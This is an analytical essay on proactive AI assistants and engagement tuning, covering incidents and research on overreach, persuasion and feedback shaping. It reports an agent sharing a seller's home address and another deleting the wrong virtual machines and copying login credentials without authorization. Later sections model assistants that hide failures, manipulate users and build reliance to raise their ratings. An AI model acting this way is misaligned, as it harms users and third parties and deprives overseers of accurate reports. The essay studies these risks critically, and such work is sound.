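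Horvitz also allows for asking the user first. Suppose a question takes 0.25 units of attention and the user always answers correctly. With the full cost of 45 in the score, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 5% and about 99.4%, and cancel without asking only above that. With the incomplete cost of 5, it would cancel without asking above 95%. Asking therefore protects the user a lot even when the score leaves out part of the cost. Dots have a step of this kind. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reports that an automatic check decides which tasks to hand back to the user.

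Counting complaints about permission requests in the score could remove this protection. If the complaints raised the penalty for asking to 2.5 units, asking would never score best, and the assistant would again cancel whenever p was above 50%.

Users' reactions may supply some of the missing penalty, because people object when an assistant misjudges how far to go on its own. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) describes a study in which 30 participants were given scenarios where an assistant sometimes made this mistake. Trust fell sharply after a single misjudgement, even when the assistant had done the task correctly, and did not always recover when the assistant returned to the participant's preferred behaviour. A company that measured this trust could detect overstepping before it did much damage.

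But the participants knew what the assistant had done, and users often don't. Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of language model and supporting software in simulations lasting several days, and used language models to rate how much a user would trust each one. The ratings changed little when the assistant misjudged how far to go, and mostly depended on how well it did the task. A company that used language models to score its assistant might therefore miss the mistake that the human participants minded most.

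### When assistants went further than their users asked

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He was selling a keyboard for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which drew on screenshots Robb posted. A buyer named Usman arranged to collect it and received Robb's address. He reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

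Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes The Guardian's report, which draws on both men's accounts. Usman had come with his wife and daughter, and thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. An hour after he gave up, he received an apology from Robb's account saying that Robb had "got tied up". But Robb didn't know that anyone had agreed to buy the keyboard until late that night, when Muse sent him a message explaining what had gone wrong.

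Robb had requested part of this by asking Muse to manage the listing. He had also entered his address as the pickup location, but he says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers or to accept low offers. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse looks for an existing permission that covers an action and asks the user only if it finds none. Muse may have treated the pickup location as such a permission, but NDTV Profit notes that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account explains Muse's decisions.

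The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Robb and Usman made amends and that Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had happened. Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. But these steps couldn't give Usman's family back their evening or make Robb's address private again. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* quotes Robb as relieved that his apartment building has security.

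OpenAI published several cases of its own in the GPT-5.6 system card. Before the release, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, on records of its staff's coding work. Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continued the same sessions from the same points, using simulated tools. An automated monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the absolute rates were low.

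The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI also saw a similar increase in misconduct when its staff used Sol for actual work. OpenAI cautions that these results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it, where people use the models differently.

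In one incident from actual work, a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

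In another incident, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorization. This destroyed nothing, but copied credentials are a security risk until someone finds and cancels them.

Customers reported larger losses after the release. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had mistakenly run destructive tests and cleared a database's tables. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said it had permanently deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given it full access to the computer. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies these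 events as direct harm. But the entry's summary is AI-generated and relies on press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm the reports.

In cases like these, an assistant using Horvitz's rule has to estimate p separately for each step that has consequences of its own, such as giving this buyer Robb's address tonight. LookOut estimated the probability that the user had a certain goal, but here the users had made their goals clear. Robb wanted to sell his keyboard, and the OpenAI user wanted to delete some virtual machines. If the assistant sets p to the probability of the general goal, p will be near 1 and pass almost any threshold.

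These cases show overreach, but they don't show that engagement tuning caused it. OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to treating actions as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited them. It suspects the increase is partly because Sol is more persistent than GPT-5.5. No public account establishes a cause for Muse's behaviour. Engagement tuning could make overreach more common if the score leaves out the harm overreach does, but testing that would require comparing assistants that differ only in their tuning.

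### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take actions that can't be undone. It uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as running code or sending a message, by agents that Anthropic's customers run on its models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

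The 0.8% figure is reassuring about single steps but less so about whole tasks. If a task took 50 steps and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about one task in three would contain at least one irreversible step:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

Irreversible steps probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending a batch of emails, which would lower the share of tasks affected. Anthropic couldn't determine that share because it could only examine these calls one at a time.

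The sampled calls also differ from what Muse and dots do. Almost half came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. A personal assistant sends more messages and makes more bookings, so more of its actions may be irreversible. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Meta and OpenAI released these assistants.

The classifications are also uncertain. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data. Where they could check Claude's judgements, it had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

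Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent worked), then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Agents that monitored email and alerted staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Agents that installed bug fixes on live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. These rough scores suggest that an agent can work quite independently without much danger if it only sends alerts to the people it works for.

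### The Hawaii missile alert and a calendar hold

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The message said it was not a drill. People took shelter wherever they could, and some called their families to say goodbye. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The case shows how much harm an alert can do, though it isn't evidence about tuning, because an employee sent the warning by mistake.

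A calendar hold is an action with very little effect. Suppose an assistant reads an email about a possible lunch on Thursday and blocks out an hour in the user's calendar without asking. The entry will stay there if the user never responds. LookOut did much the same in 1999 when it created tentative appointments. If the guess is wrong, the user deletes the entry. At worst, a colleague sees that the hour is taken and suggests another time.

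| Case | Can anyone undo it? | Who else does it affect? | When does someone notice? | Does the harm need the user to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False missile warning | The agency can correct the message, but not undo the fear or what people did | Anyone who hears of it or gets in the way of people seeking shelter | Within minutes | Partly; the fear is immediate, but other harm depends on what people do |
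| Calendar hold | Yes, in a second | Perhaps a colleague | When the user next checks the calendar | No |
| Muse shares Robb's address | No | The buyer and his family | Late the same night | No |
| Sol clears the wrong virtual machines | Perhaps not | OpenAI doesn't say | During the work or soon after | No |

Reversibility, effects on third parties and delay don't distinguish actions from alerts. The missile warning was an alert that caused irreversible harm, while a calendar hold is an action that anyone can undo. Both alerts and actions can affect other people, and both can cause harm that takes time to appear. Annoyance with notifications, for example, can build up for months before a company sees the loss.

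The remaining property, whether the harm needs the user's cooperation, does distinguish them. For a message, the cost of being wrong is roughly:

cost = distraction + (chance that the user follows it) × damage

If an assistant wrongly suggests cancelling the subscription and one user in ten follows such advice, the average harm is 0.25 + 0.1 × 45 = 4.75 units. If the assistant cancels the subscription itself, the user can't reject the mistake, and the harm is the full 45 units. In Hawaii, people were likely to follow the message because they had only minutes to decide and no easy way to check it, so leaving the decision to them gave little protection. The calendar hold doesn't need the user's approval, but it does almost no harm.

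The argument that assistants differ from notification systems therefore depends on the absence of a human step. Users will ignore most of the poor messages that a badly tuned notification policy sends, but a badly tuned assistant with permission to act can carry out every poor decision it makes. These mistakes do little damage if the user can easily undo them. The problem is worse when the harm is delayed or falls on third parties, because the score then leaves it out.

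This also means a suggestion is safer than an action only if users are willing to reject bad advice. If the assistant's wording led nine users in ten to follow the wrong suggestion to cancel, the average cost would rise from 4.75 to 40.75 units, almost as high as if the assistant had cancelled without asking.

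## Persuasive text written for one person

The wording of a bad suggestion affects how many users follow it, and a proactive assistant can tailor that wording to each reader. According to OpenAI, a dot can use health and financial information that the user chooses to share.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A message informs if it gives the user facts and leaves the conclusion to them. It persuades if it argues for a conclusion with reasons that bear on the decision. It manipulates if it influences the user by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. An assistant could do any of these when a user's video subscription goes from $12 to $15.

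| Kind of influence | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Informing | "Your video service now charges $15 a month, up from $12." |
| Persuading | "The rise comes to $36 a year. A rival has most of the series you watch for $10 a month, but you couldn't get your old rate back if you left." |
| Manipulating | "You told me the rent keeps you awake. How much longer will you let these people take your money? Say yes and I'll end it tonight." |

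The manipulative message need not contain any false statements. The user may really have said that about the rent, but $3 a month makes little difference to it, and the message works by upsetting and hurrying them. Mentioning the rent wouldn't be manipulative if the user had asked for help cutting their spending, because it would then be a relevant reason. The persuasive message would become misleading if the assistant left out the old rate, even if everything in it was true.

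One rough check is whether a message would still persuade the user if they knew why the assistant had chosen those words. The $36 would still be a reason to agree, but the line about the rent would no longer be persuasive if the assistant added that worried people agree more often.

A company that tunes its assistant on users' replies does not apply this check. A "yes" that the assistant gets through distress raises its score as much as one it gets through good reasons.

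### Duolingo's prepared reminders

Some notification systems choose wording too. Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends users daily reminders to practise. Staff write the reminders, and software previously chose among them at random. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes a system that learns which reminder to send.

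A bandit algorithm tries many options, tracks which succeed most often, and chooses those more. Duolingo uses one to choose reminders, and a reminder succeeds when the learner completes a lesson. The company's engineers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo: the AI behind the meme* explains that they had to change the usual method in two ways.

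First, some reminders suit only some learners. People who have practised every day for months will usually do a lesson whatever message they get, so a reminder written for them looks more effective than it is. Duolingo's engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. Second, a reminder works best when the learner hasn't seen it lately, but an ordinary bandit algorithm would keep sending the best one. Duolingo's algorithm lowers a reminder's score after each use and then lets it recover, following the curve the company uses to model how people forget words.

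Yancey and Settles report that the algorithm raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. These are useful gains for a large app, but they come from choosing well among short messages that people had already written.

Prepared messages can also play on feelings. Deconstructor of Fun, a games-industry site, reproduces one in which a cartoon character says it would be "a bummer" to lose a 36-day streak. Duolingo concedes that most people have probably felt a bit guilty after swiping a reminder away. The woman who writes the newsletter Normcore Tech said one such reminder made her feel "super guilty every time".

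However, these messages push people towards a lesson in a course they chose to take. So many people receive the same messages that they are effectively public, which is why Duolingo's nagging owl became an internet joke. If an assistant writes a guilt-inducing message for one user, nobody else will recognize it.

### Alerts that language models write

Language models now write push notifications too, so notification systems and AI assistants are becoming more alike. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose staff could write only a few thousand notifications a day. A language model drafts several notifications from a description of a video, in different styles such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A second, smaller model picks the draft it predicts will get the most clicks. To train this second model, the engineers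 sent small groups of users different messages about the same video and recorded which did better.

In a live test, the click rate on the rewritten messages rose by 14.08%, but the number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. The rewritten messages replaced ones from a much larger language model, so the gain came from better training and selection. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) collects results from social media, food delivery and online shopping, where reported improvements in click rates range from 1% to 14.5%. It cautions that companies often changed other parts of their systems at the same time.

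Kuaishou's engineers also explored tuning the model that writes the text on predicted clicks, but have held off on using it. Celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks, and Bie and colleagues warn that a model tuned this way can learn to add them whether or not they match the video. A system that writes the text can therefore raise its score by making things up, which isn't possible for a policy that only decides whether to send or hold a notification.

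Kuaishou's system writes notification text for each video, and everyone in the test group who was sent the same video got the same text. The text makes no argument, and the system can't answer questions. A personal assistant can make arguments and answer questions, using what it knows about the reader.

### What makes AI persuasive in conversation

Most large experiments on AI persuasion are about political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

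| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 to 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

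A short unasked message has room for one or two claims, so it should persuade much less than these conversations did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, included a closer comparison. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, some of whom only read a 200-word message written by an AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, but the message alone still moved people by about 7 points.

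Even this comparison probably overstates what a notification can do. The readers had signed up for a paid study, and 200 words is long for a phone alert. Someone who gets a message they didn't ask for at work can ignore it. But if they reply, the assistant can give more reasons and answer their objections, and the exchange starts to resemble the conversations in the experiments.

The same experiments cast some doubt on how much personal data helps an AI persuade. Giving the AI information about the participant increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method of personalization added more than one point. The information consisted of the participant's initial opinion, their explanation of it and, for some methods, nine facts such as age and political party.

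An assistant has much more information than that, and some of it bears directly on the user's decision. A person's age has little bearing on whether a tax policy is good, but the fact that the user's daughter watches the video service every Friday is a reason to keep it. An assistant can use such facts to give better advice, or it can leave out the ones that would make the user refuse, and the political experiments tested neither.

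Hackenburg and colleagues tested tuning by training a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. They then had the AI generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one predicted to persuade most. This is much like Kuaishou's method, except that it selects for persuasion instead of clicks. The tuning raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain for leading commercial models was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies differed less from each other. Across the experiments, the techniques that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

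*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed AI's ability to draft many replies and send the most persuasive one as an advantage over human persuaders. It also listed the ability to contact each person as often as is most effective. Notification policies already set the frequency of contact this way.

### From opinions to choices

Approving a cancellation is an action, and studies of how AI changes people's opinions may be poor predictors of how it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which talking to an AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

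The comparison with expert humans also included a test with real money. Participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Such effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This makes lasting changes in belief less of a concern, but it doesn't protect a user deciding whether to let an assistant cancel a subscription. The user has to agree only long enough to press a button, and the subscription is cancelled before the effect wears off.

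The experiment closest to the subscription case is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot.

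| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

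The second and third rows differ only in the instruction to persuade, so the persuasive wording more than doubled the share. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to that share. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than with neutral wording.

Persuasion didn't make participants noticeably readier to give up the book they had chosen. They could swap it for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no statistically significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade, so most of those who had kept their book still did. A test that accepts influence if it survives disclosure would therefore have accepted much of this persuasion. One explanation is that participants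 were choosing among many books they might have liked, so being steered did them little harm.

All the participants had come to choose a book, and those who used a chatbot expected it to recommend some. A user who gets an unsolicited message about a bill wasn't planning to make a choice and may be harder to persuade. On the other hand, users usually have some trust in a personal assistant by the time it makes a suggestion, and these chatbots were new to the participants.

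### One sentence after a goodbye

In these experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what commercial products do without such an instruction. They tested six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. They used a language model to play the user in 1,200 short chats, ended each chat with a goodbye, and recorded the reply.

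In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The rates ranged from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth app, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. This suggests that manipulative goodbyes are avoidable, but it doesn't show that the other companies had tuned their chatbots to produce them. Some of the chatbots play fictional characters, and their clinginess may come from the fiction the models learned from.

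To measure the effects, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and the participant could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, with the plain goodbye reworded to be more neutral, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

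| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages from the user | Average further time | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
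| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. Some participants stayed to object, and many answered politely while repeating that they had to go. Hinting that there was more to tell made people curious and kept them longest, without making them more inclined to quit. In another experiment with 1,160 people, this hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

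These replies are closer in form to notifications than the political conversations are, because each is a sentence or two that the user hadn't asked for. But the users were already in a chat they had agreed to, so the size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to notifications sent to a phone in someone's pocket.

An assistant could easily use the same technique. It could write "Your video service now costs $15", which the user can read without opening anything, or "I noticed something odd about your video service", which makes them open the chat to find out more. A company that tuned its assistant to increase opens would favour the second message. Going by the ratings, few users would resent it enough to leave, so the risk of opt-outs that keeps companies from sending too many alerts might not keep them from sending messages like this.

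### When the assistant writes its own approval request

The calculation based on Horvitz's rule assumed that users always answer correctly when asked, so asking for approval protected them. But the assistant that proposes cancelling the subscription may also write the message asking for permission. If the company tunes the assistant on how often users say yes, the tuning rewards wording that gets approval, whether or not the action is a good one.

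Suppose that the assistant can send one of two requests:

- "Cancel your video subscription? You would save $15 a month but lose your old rate for good. Someone watched it on Friday."
- "Your video service has put its price up again. Shall I stop them charging you?"

The second request is short and friendly, and both of its sentences could be true, but it leaves out everything that might lead the user to refuse. Suppose 100 users get each request, and 30 of them would want to cancel if they knew all the facts. As before, a wanted cancellation brings 5 units of benefit and an unwanted one does 45 units of harm. The approval figures are invented.

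| | Full request | Request that leaves out the drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the 30 who would want to cancel | 28 | 30 |
| Approvals from the 70 who wouldn't | 2 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 60% |
| Net effect on users | 28 × 5 − 2 × 45 = +50 | 30 × 5 − 30 × 45 = −1,200 |

Tuning on acceptance would favour the second request, because it doubles the score. Kuaishou's method of drafting several messages and keeping the one with the best predicted response would do this without anyone intending it, if approvals replaced clicks. The result would also look better than an unapproved action, because the log would record that the user had agreed.

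This argument is only about what tuning could do, since Meta and OpenAI haven't disclosed their scoring. The acceptance rate can also rise because the assistant gets better at judging which actions a user wants, or explains them more clearly. A company couldn't tell from the rate alone which of these causes was responsible.

Experiments on approval requests have so far tested their content more than their rhetoric. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers approval screens with different amounts of detail. Those who saw more about an action and its background approved fewer unsafe actions. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that leaving information out of a request can lead people to approve more unsafe actions. The most detailed screens also took their facts from a separate record of the agent's actions,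 so the agent could not choose what to mention.

Plain wording doesn't fully protect people either. The requests in Yan's (2026) study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* described each action without recommending it, and people still approved many actions that went beyond their instructions.

Neither study compared neutral requests with requests selected for acceptance. The book experiment comes closest because it changed how a chatbot described the products and kept the interface the same, but its participants were choosing a book, not authorizing an agent. A direct test would propose the same action to two groups, showing one a request in a fixed format and the other the version that had received the most approvals. Researchers would then need to find out which approvals had been mistakes, perhaps a month later. They would need to check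 users' accounts as well as ask for their opinions, because the assistant could also influence how users rate the outcome.

### Reasons that someone can check

One advantage of written persuasion over a notification policy is that readers can examine the argument. An outsider can measure how many alerts LinkedIn's policy sends and how people react, but the numbers behind its choices contain no reasons that anyone could dispute. If an assistant writes that cancelling will save $180 a year, a reader can check that against the bill. The reader can also notice that the assistant compared prices but never mentioned the daughter.

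In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 466,769 claims, and found that accuracy fell as persuasion rose. A company or an auditor could check approval requests the same way, and could also count how often the requests omitted a cost that appeared in the user's records.

The people who receive the messages are less able to do this. In the comparison with expert humans, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Each user also sees only their own messages, so they can't know that another person with the same bill got a fuller explanation. Comparing messages requires access to many users' logs.

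Reading a message also can't reveal everything about how a system chose it. According to *TIME*'s findings about Muse, the assistant can learn that someone responds better to nudges late in the evening. A request sent at 11 p.m. may be fairly worded and still exploit the user's tiredness. The system times the request by predicting the user's reaction, much as a notification policy does, but the text doesn't show this.

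An experiment can reveal some of what an auditor would miss by reading the text. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they could attribute those books' extra sales to the promotion. An auditor could give two copies of an assistant the same inbox, bill and user history, but tell only one that the rival video service pays a fee for new customers. If that copy recommends the switch more often, leaves out the old rate or waits until late evening to ask, the fee is the likely cause.

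## How an assistant can shape the feedback that tunes it

A message worded to win approval affects one decision, but an assistant that works for the same person for months can also affect how that person judges everything it does later. Feedback shaping occurs when the company tunes the assistant on those judgements, which the assistant helped to produce.

### Ratings that depend on the user's state

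Suppose a user rates the assistant's unasked work at the end of each month. (Replies, approvals or return visits would serve as well.) The rating depends on what the assistant did and on the user's state, meaning the beliefs, habits and reliance behind the judgement. What the assistant does this month also changes the state in which the user will judge it next month:

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

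Here rₜ is the rating in month t, sₜ is the user's state, aₜ is what the assistant does, and eₜ is everything else that happens to the user. This month's action helps to produce sₜ₊₁, so it also affects next month's rating, R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁). The assistant can also affect a rating through the user's state within a single month, if its report changes what the user believes about the work before the user rates it.

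An assistant can shape its feedback without planning to. A training method that favours whatever came before high ratings will favour actions that leave users in a generous mood, even if nothing in the system represents that mood.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study the general case, in which an algorithm changes the data it later receives. They stress that this isn't bad in itself. When a collision warning system works well, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen. An assistant that teaches someone to read an energy bill also changes how that person later reacts, and few people would object.

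Notification policies shape feedback too. Twitter's policy, for example, took into account how ignored notifications affect later ones. A policy can also change which users still receive notifications. If half of an app's users open 10% of their notifications and the other half open 2%, the average is 6%. If the second group then disables notifications, the average rises to 10%, even though no message has improved.

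### What an assistant can change

An assistant can influence later reactions by several means that a notification policy lacks.

An assistant that works in the background produces many results it doesn't report. Suppose in one month it saves the user $20 on broadband, finds a cheaper flight, and misses the deadline for a $300 refund on a television. If it mentions only the savings, the user will think it did well. LinkedIn's policy also determines what people see, but a post it holds back isn't evidence of how well the policy works.

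The assistant also writes the account of its own work. If it spends the night rebooking a trip, the user may see only a paragraph about it in the morning. That account can be honest, as when Muse told Matt Robb that his keyboard sale had gone wrong. But if users give lower ratings to bad news, tuning on those ratings will discourage honesty.

An assistant can also shape its feedback through the memory that describes the user. In Oh and colleagues' general design for proactive agents, the agent acts on a model of the user and the situation, then updates its records with its own actions and the user's feedback. LinkedIn's system does something similar with counts of visits and messages. An assistant may instead write descriptions, such as "prefers short updates". If it wrote that note because the user once skimmed a long message, its later reports would be shorter and might leave out failures.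 The user would then have less to complain about, which would seem to confirm the note.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a slower process it calls "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what a person wants toward what suits the system's own objective, and then appears only to be serving the person's wishes. The paper argues that this could happen but does not test it with an experiment.

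Finally, an assistant can make the user more reliant on it. A person who handed their bills over to an assistant a year ago may no longer know what they pay for electricity, so they can't easily tell whether it is handling the bills well. If they quit, they would also have to manage the bills themselves again. Both effects make the user less likely to mute the assistant or quit, which weakens the opt-out signal.

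An assistant can also make reliance look like trust. Oh and colleagues suggest estimating a user's trust partly from how much the user lets the agent do on its own. For instance, a software developer who starts reviewing edits that the agent used to make alone may have lost confidence in it. But a user who can no longer do the work would also let the agent do more on its own.

Reliance isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who have satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see their situation accurately or to act on their own values.

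### Five periods of ratings

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how training could reward this influence. An assistant handles 100 small tasks in each period, and 20 of them fail. The user gives 0.8 for a success and 0.3 for a failure that the assistant admits. If it reports plainly, its average rating is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7

The assistant could instead build reliance by explaining less and taking over jobs the user used to do. The user dislikes this at first and rates it 0.5 on average. By the next period the user has lost track of the accounts and is glad that something is looking after them, so the average settles at 0.9, even though just as many tasks fail as before.

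Or the assistant could report every failure as a success, and every task would get 0.8 as long as the user didn't find out.

| Strategy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report plainly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Build reliance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Hide failures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Consider the choice between plain reporting and building reliance. A one-step learner, which counts only the current rating, picks plain reporting because 0.7 is more than 0.5. A learner that adds up all five ratings picks reliance. It doesn't have to look far ahead, since the two strategies tie after two periods and reliance leads by 2.3 to 2.1 after three. If the learner multiplies each later rating by a further discount factor γ, reliance wins over the five periods when:

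γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 1

This is true when γ is above about 0.52.

The one-step learner isn't safe either. If hiding failures is also an option, it picks that, because the flattering report earns 0.8 at once.

Building reliance and holding back a weak notification both give up some score now for a higher score later. Twitter's policy learned to hold back because it was trained over a long horizon. The same kind of horizon would also reward an assistant for changing the user, because the sum of ratings rises whether the assistant serves the user better or makes the user easier to please.

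The company couldn't tell from the ratings alone which had happened. An assistant's rating might also rise from 0.5 to 0.9 if it spent the first period learning its way around the user's accounts and then made fewer mistakes. To distinguish the two cases, the company would have to count the failures.

### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Before assistants like Muse existed, researchers studied these incentives in recommender systems, which choose articles, videos or products to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A recommender could therefore raise its score by moving users towards those tastes.

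Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that considered only immediate engagement with one that considered long-term engagement. They scored the items users picked by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations were a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
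|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would have found its selections worthless by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. A company that tracked only engagement would conclude that the long-horizon recommender was better.

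Training on all three scores nearly eliminated this harm but cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. This training also requires a model of how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues learned one from simulated interaction logs, and a recommender trained with it did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. But they had to make assumptions about how people choose among items, and they designed the setting so that changing people's tastes would increase the recommender's reward. The experiment therefore shows that a long horizon can reward such influence, but not how often this happens with real users.

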